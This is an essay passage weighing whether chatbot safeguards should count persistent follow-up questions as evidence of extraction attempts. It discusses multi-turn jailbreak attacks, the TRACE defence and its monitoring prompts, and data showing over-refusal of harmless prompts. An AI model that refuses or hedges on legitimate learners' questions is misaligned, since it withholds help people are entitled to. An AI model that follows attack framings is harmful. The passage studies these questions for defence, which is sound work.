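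A company can justify a wider safety margin if its filter sends flagged questions to a slightly weaker model and tells the user. If it blocks questions outright or secretly weakens the answers, it needs better evidence that the questions it flags are dangerous. The most useful evidence would be the share of flags that are mistaken, broken down by subject. Anthropic's published figures for Fable 5 give the number of interventions, or the change in that number, but not how many were mistaken.

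## Whether curiosity should count as a warning sign

A student and someone planning a murder may both be curious enough to ask thirty increasingly exact questions about poisons. Safeguard designers have to decide whether persistence alone should make an assistant warier. Some safety instructions already count it as a warning sign.

### Persistence in a safety prompt

*TRACE* includes a safety prompt that the researchers wrote as a baseline to compare with their own defence. It tells a model to review the whole conversation before each reply and consider whether earlier turns make the current request more dangerous than it appears. It lists framings to watch for, including fictional contexts, claims of authority and "incremental requests". It also tells the model not to "over-refuse on the basis of sensitive topics alone".

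The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with no defence, with this prompt, and with their own training. They used seven automated attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, and two sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The table shows average percentages.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 93.0 |
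| Baseline prompt | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| TRACE | 14.5 | 93.3 |

The baseline prompt cut successful attacks by 31 percentage points, but it also cut full answers to harmless prompts by 32 points. There was still a great deal of over-refusal despite the warning against it. Similarly, the prompted monitor that Guo and colleagues tested stepped in on nearly every harmless turn.

The words "incremental requests" probably did not cause this drop, because every harmless prompt was a single message. The baseline also wrapped each user message in a general reminder not to produce harmful content, which may have made the model more cautious about everything. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction can sound balanced but have lopsided effects. It did not test what happens to a learner who asks incrementally.

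TRACE's own prompt is more careful about ordinary curiosity. It lists 11 signs of manipulation, including a conversation that narrows from a broad subject towards harmful details. Another sign is splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, but the prompt excludes "ordinary step-by-step questioning". If a user keeps rewording a request that the assistant has consistently refused, the prompt tells the model to treat this as a strong sign of an attack, even if the latest wording is milder.

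In attack conversations, the trained model detected at least one warning sign on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations, it detected almost none at any stage. The researchers conclude that the model responds to manipulation and not to sensitive subjects. But the harmless conversations in this comparison were probably about ordinary subjects, since the paper labels harmless conversations about sensitive subjects separately.

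The training data included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, written so that the earlier turns escalate towards an alarming but acceptable question. That is a sensible way to teach a model not to refuse a toxicology student. However, the over-refusal tests used only single prompts, so they do not show whether the model would still answer the student's tenth question.

### What persistence adds to suspicion

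Harm can accumulate over several answers, which is a reason to keep track of the answers, as TurnGate does. It isn't a reason to treat persistence as a warning sign by counting the user's questions, because twenty answers that leave out an essential part are less dangerous than two that supply it.

Another argument is that a whole conversation reveals more than a single message. Livelsberger's questions support this, but they stood out because of their combination of subjects. If he had spent the same hour asking only about fireworks displays, he would have looked like an enthusiast. Persistence can only strengthen a suspicion that the subject has already raised. Someone who spends an evening asking increasingly exact questions about sourdough is as persistent as someone asking about nerve agents, but gives no cause for concern.

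Persistent curiosity cannot strengthen suspicion much if most serious learners are persistent too. Suppose 80% of chemistry students who study a dangerous subject narrow their questions as they go. Even if every extractor also did so, seeing a user narrow their questions would multiply the odds that they are an extractor by only 1.25. If half of the students narrowed their questions, it would multiply the odds by at most 2. Nobody has measured how many students do this when studying dangerous subjects, but narrowing is common in ordinary searches and conversations.

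Rewording a request after a refusal could be stronger evidence of extraction than curiosity is, because an extractor needs the refused content, while many learners can accept an alternative or move on. But a learner refused by mistake also has a good reason to try again, so the strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the assistant's refusals are.

Suppose 90% of refused extractors and a third of refused learners reword their requests (both figures are invented). If half of all refused users are extractors, about 73% of those who reword will be extractors. If only a tenth are extractors, the share falls to 23%. A company whose filter often refuses harmless requests should therefore be slower to treat rewording as a sign of extraction.

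### The penalty for going deeper

Counting persistence also casts the most suspicion on the people who learn most thoroughly. Suppose a monitor treats each narrowing question as 1.1 times as likely to come from an extractor as from a learner. After thirty such questions, its odds of extraction would be about 17 times as high as at the start. A student who worked through the subject properly would therefore look much worse than one who asked a single question and left. Most of that increase would be a mistake, because the later questions follow naturally from the earlier ones and add little new evidence.

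Suspicion can also produce more of the behaviour that caused it. When TRACE's model classifies a conversation as heading somewhere harmful, but can answer the current question safely, it gives general help and leaves out practical details. A student who receives a vague answer will probably ask a more exact question. That looks like further narrowing, and a third attempt may look like an effort to get round the model's safeguards. Training penalised a risk score one step too low twice as heavily as one a step too high, which would make the model more cautious in doubtful cases.

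An extractor can avoid some of this by opening a new chat for each question, which a learner has little reason to do because she wants the assistant to remember what it has already explained.

An assistant can accept these objections and still treat the thirtieth question differently from the first. An exact question about a toxin can require a much more dangerous answer than a general one. The assistant can be stricter for that reason without assuming that someone who asks an exact question is more likely to be a poisoner.

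### A law that would have counted views

The United Kingdom had a similar argument about reading. The Terrorism Act 2000 already made it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist. In June 2018, the government proposed to extend the offence to anyone who viewed such material online three or more times, and to raise the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Legislative Scrutiny* (2018), a report by members of both houses of Parliament, explains that the material could be different each time and the viewings could be any length of time apart.

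The government argued that repeatedly viewing such material could do damage whether or not the person kept a copy. The existing law covered downloads but not streaming. The threshold of three viewings was presumably meant to spare people who clicked by accident.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that the offence could catch academics, journalists and "those with inquisitive or even foolish minds". Max Hill, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had said the previous year that "thought without action must not be criminalised". Clive Walker, a law professor, told the committee that researchers had found no clear path from viewing extremist material to becoming an active terrorist. France's Constitutional Court had twice struck down a similar law, partly because it did not require proof that the reader adhered to terrorist ideology.

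The British bill allowed a defence of "reasonable excuse" but did not define it. Liberty, a civil rights group, argued that this would not reassure a reporter facing a possible 15-year sentence. Reporters Without Borders added that journalists might be able to use the defence only after the stress of a trial. The committee recommended that the offence cover only people with terrorist intent, and that the law spell out what counts as a legitimate reason.

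Parliament accepted only part of this. The *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* does not require three viewings or terrorist intent. A single viewing became enough, as The Register's *New UK counter-terror laws come into force today* (2019) reported. But the Act lists some reasonable excuses, including journalism, academic research, and cases where the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, what the document contained. The list is open, so a court can accept other reasons.

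Counting views would have been a poor way to separate readers from plotters, because someone building a bomb might need only one manual, once, while a historian of terrorism might open hundreds. The final law is harsher on someone who looks once out of curiosity, but it makes guilt depend on the content and the reason for viewing it, not on how often someone returns to a subject.

The listed excuses still favour people with recognised roles. A retired teacher who wants to understand a bombing in the news is neither a journalist nor an academic researcher, and would have to persuade a jury to accept some other excuse. Verified access to AI systems has the same weakness, because it helps people with credentials much more than people who are merely curious.

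A court can hear evidence about a reader's life, while an assistant usually has only the conversation. But refusing to answer a question does far less harm than sending someone to prison, so a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court.

### Reading after the Snowden disclosures

Liberty worried that people who would never be prosecuted would still stop reading. Researchers call this a *chilling effect*. They had a chance to measure it after June 2013, when news organisations began publishing disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the agency's online surveillance.

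Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the June 2013 news. He chose articles that matched terrorism-related keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The data covered 32 months and more than 81 million page views. Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the news.

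Penney then estimated the immediate drop in June while accounting for the existing trend. He did the same for other groups of articles that were less likely to worry readers.

| Articles | Estimated immediate drop |
|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | 34% |
| The same articles without the one on Hamas | 24% |
| The 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19%, not statistically significant |
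| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views, Penney attributes only about 10 or 11 points of the drop to something specific to terrorism articles. The comparison with articles about security agencies is less clear, because their views fell by 19%, only seven points less than those of the most sensitive terrorism articles. After a correction for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, the drops were 7% for the security agency articles and 25% for the terrorism articles, which supports Penney's explanation much better. The estimated size of the chilling effect therefore depends a good deal on the statistical model.

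The evidence that it lasted depends on one article. Wars in Gaza caused huge spikes in views of the Hamas page in November 2012 and July 2014. With that page included, the long-term trend did not change significantly after June 2013, but without it, monthly views went from rising to falling. Removing such an unusual page is reasonable, but a lasting change in what people read should not be so sensitive to one article.

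Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is more consistent with a minority of readers reacting than with widespread fear.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in Google searches. Tucker summarised their study in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). They followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Other people rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. US searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5% after the disclosures.

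Lumley (2014), in *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, accepted a small change but questioned the explanation. Searches in other privacy-sensitive categories had fallen by a similar amount, so he argued that either something else caused the drop or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. Penney lists further weaknesses in the study. It had no true control group, its data ended in December 2013, and some users may have made the same searches on another search engine.

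*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) found little lasting change in how people protected their privacy. US use of Tor, a system that hides what people do online, rose by up to 10%, but only between the third and fifth weeks after Snowden's leaks. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% in the first week and then fell below their original level.

Preibusch's findings are compatible with Penney's, because people can avoid a subject without installing privacy software. But Preibusch's findings make it less likely that the disclosures worried most internet users for long. The disclosures plausibly had a modest immediate chilling effect, but it is doubtful that the effect was permanent.

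### Why honest chatbot users may disguise their questions

Being watched by a government is different from having a chatbot treat follow-up questions as suspicious. People give chatbots more personal detail than they type into a search engine, which could make them more cautious. But they also get an immediate, useful answer, which gives them a reason to ignore their worries.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some participants feared the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot could flag them. Participants still shared sensitive details about their sexual and reproductive health. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), many respondents said they discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite reservations about privacy.

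This is evidence against the idea that worried users stay away, but surveys may miss subjects that users avoid or don't want to admit to. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reported much less sexual roleplay, creative work and software development than researchers have found in actual chat data. The paper suggests this may reflect a gap between what people say and what they do.

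Some users keep asking but change how they ask. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts about mental health, quotes a user who sticks to general terms to avoid revealing personal details. In another post, a user describes pretending to be a therapist asking on behalf of someone with the same problems.

These are innocent ways to protect one's privacy, but a monitor could easily mistake them for deception. TRACE's signs of manipulation include hypothetical framing, euphemisms and claims of professional authority. TRACE prompts the model to mark an authority claim only when the user relies on it to get past a safeguard, which should keep some of these people from being flagged. Still, if users learn that direct questions attract suspicion, more honest users may start to write like extractors.

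None of these studies measured how many questions people chose not to ask because they expected a chatbot to treat them as suspicious. Measuring this would require an experiment in which only some users know that a monitor counts their follow-ups. The claim that treating curiosity as a warning sign would discourage learning is reasonable but untested for chatbots.

### How developers tell models to think about users

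Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, has them start by considering everyone who might plausibly send an ambiguous request. OpenAI's Model Spec has its models start by assuming good intentions.

An assistant that considers everyone who might ask a question and one that assumes the best of the person asking will give the same answer to most questions. If nearly everyone who asks how a poison works has an ordinary reason, both will explain it without requiring a student to prove her innocence.

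When a rare misuse would be terrible, an assistant that considers everyone who might send a message can withhold a dangerous answer without accusing the person who asked, because it is choosing one response for the whole group. An assistant that instead assumes good intentions needs some other reason to withhold the answer, such as a limit on what it will give anyone.

The range of people a model might be talking to also narrows during a conversation. Many people might ask how a toxin affects the body, but far fewer would ask thirty questions that end with how to make it. Most casual users would stop before then, but few toxicologists would. The model should therefore compare extractors with the other people who would get that far, rather than with the general public.

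Assuming good intentions is a sensible starting point because extraction is rare. Continuing to assume them is unreasonable once a user has described a plan to hurt someone. Persistence alone is much weaker evidence of bad intent and should not be enough to reverse the assumption.

### Limits based on what the answer contains

An assistant can avoid much of this judgement by deciding in advance how much detail it will give anyone on a dangerous subject. OpenAI's "safe completions" apply this idea by having the model help as far as it safely can and leave out the dangerous part, instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal based on the user's apparent intent.

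Suppose there is one extractor for every 10,000 legitimate users, and that withholding an answer would prevent the harm. Withholding it from everyone is then worthwhile if answering an extractor is more than 10,000 times as bad as denying a legitimate user. If thirty follow-up questions really made extraction 17 times as likely, that threshold would fall to about 570.

| How much worse a miss is than a wrongly withheld answer | Without counting persistence | Counting persistence |
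|---|---|---|
| 100 times | Answer | Answer |
| 2,000 times | Answer | Withhold |
| 1,000,000 times | Withhold | Withhold |

Even though this example gives persistence generous weight as evidence, persistence changes the decision only in the middle row. A company can justify withholding instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands without considering persistence, and it should not use persistence as a reason to withhold ordinary chemistry. The dispute about curiosity is about the subjects in between, such as some work in computer security and pharmacology. A company would need good evidence that persistence has a high likelihood ratio before relying on it in those subjects.

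*TRACE* combines limits on content with judgements about users. Its model gives a conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2, gives limited help at 3, and declines or suggests something safer at 4 or 5. A conversation scores at least 4 if a natural, helpful answer would require harmful content. The choice between 2 and 3 depends on whether the conversation seems to be heading towards harm, which still involves guessing what the user is doing.

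Before choosing a score, the model separately rates how plausible an innocent explanation and a hostile one are. Both ratings can be high, and the researchers consider limited help a safe response when the two are equal. But equally plausible explanations need not be equally common. If there are thousands of learners for each extractor, nearly everyone who receives limited help will be a learner.

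### When the purpose still matters

Content limits work best when an answer would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. They do little when the danger lies in how someone plans to use ordinary information. Livelsberger asked whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, and no reasonable limit would block that question. A stalker and a worried relative could both ask how to find out where someone works. In such cases, an assistant has to look for evidence of purpose, such as a stated threat or a combination of requests that few innocent people would make.

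Limits that apply to everyone also block a toxicologist who needs the information the assistant withholds. Asking expert questions for an hour should not count against her, but it cannot replace verified access, because a well-informed extractor could ask the same questions.

Companies also have to judge people when deciding whether to ban an account or contact the police, as OpenAI did with Van Rootselaar. Someone who returns to a violent plan for weeks gives reviewers more reason to worry than someone who mentions it once, but a novelist may return to the same plot just as often.
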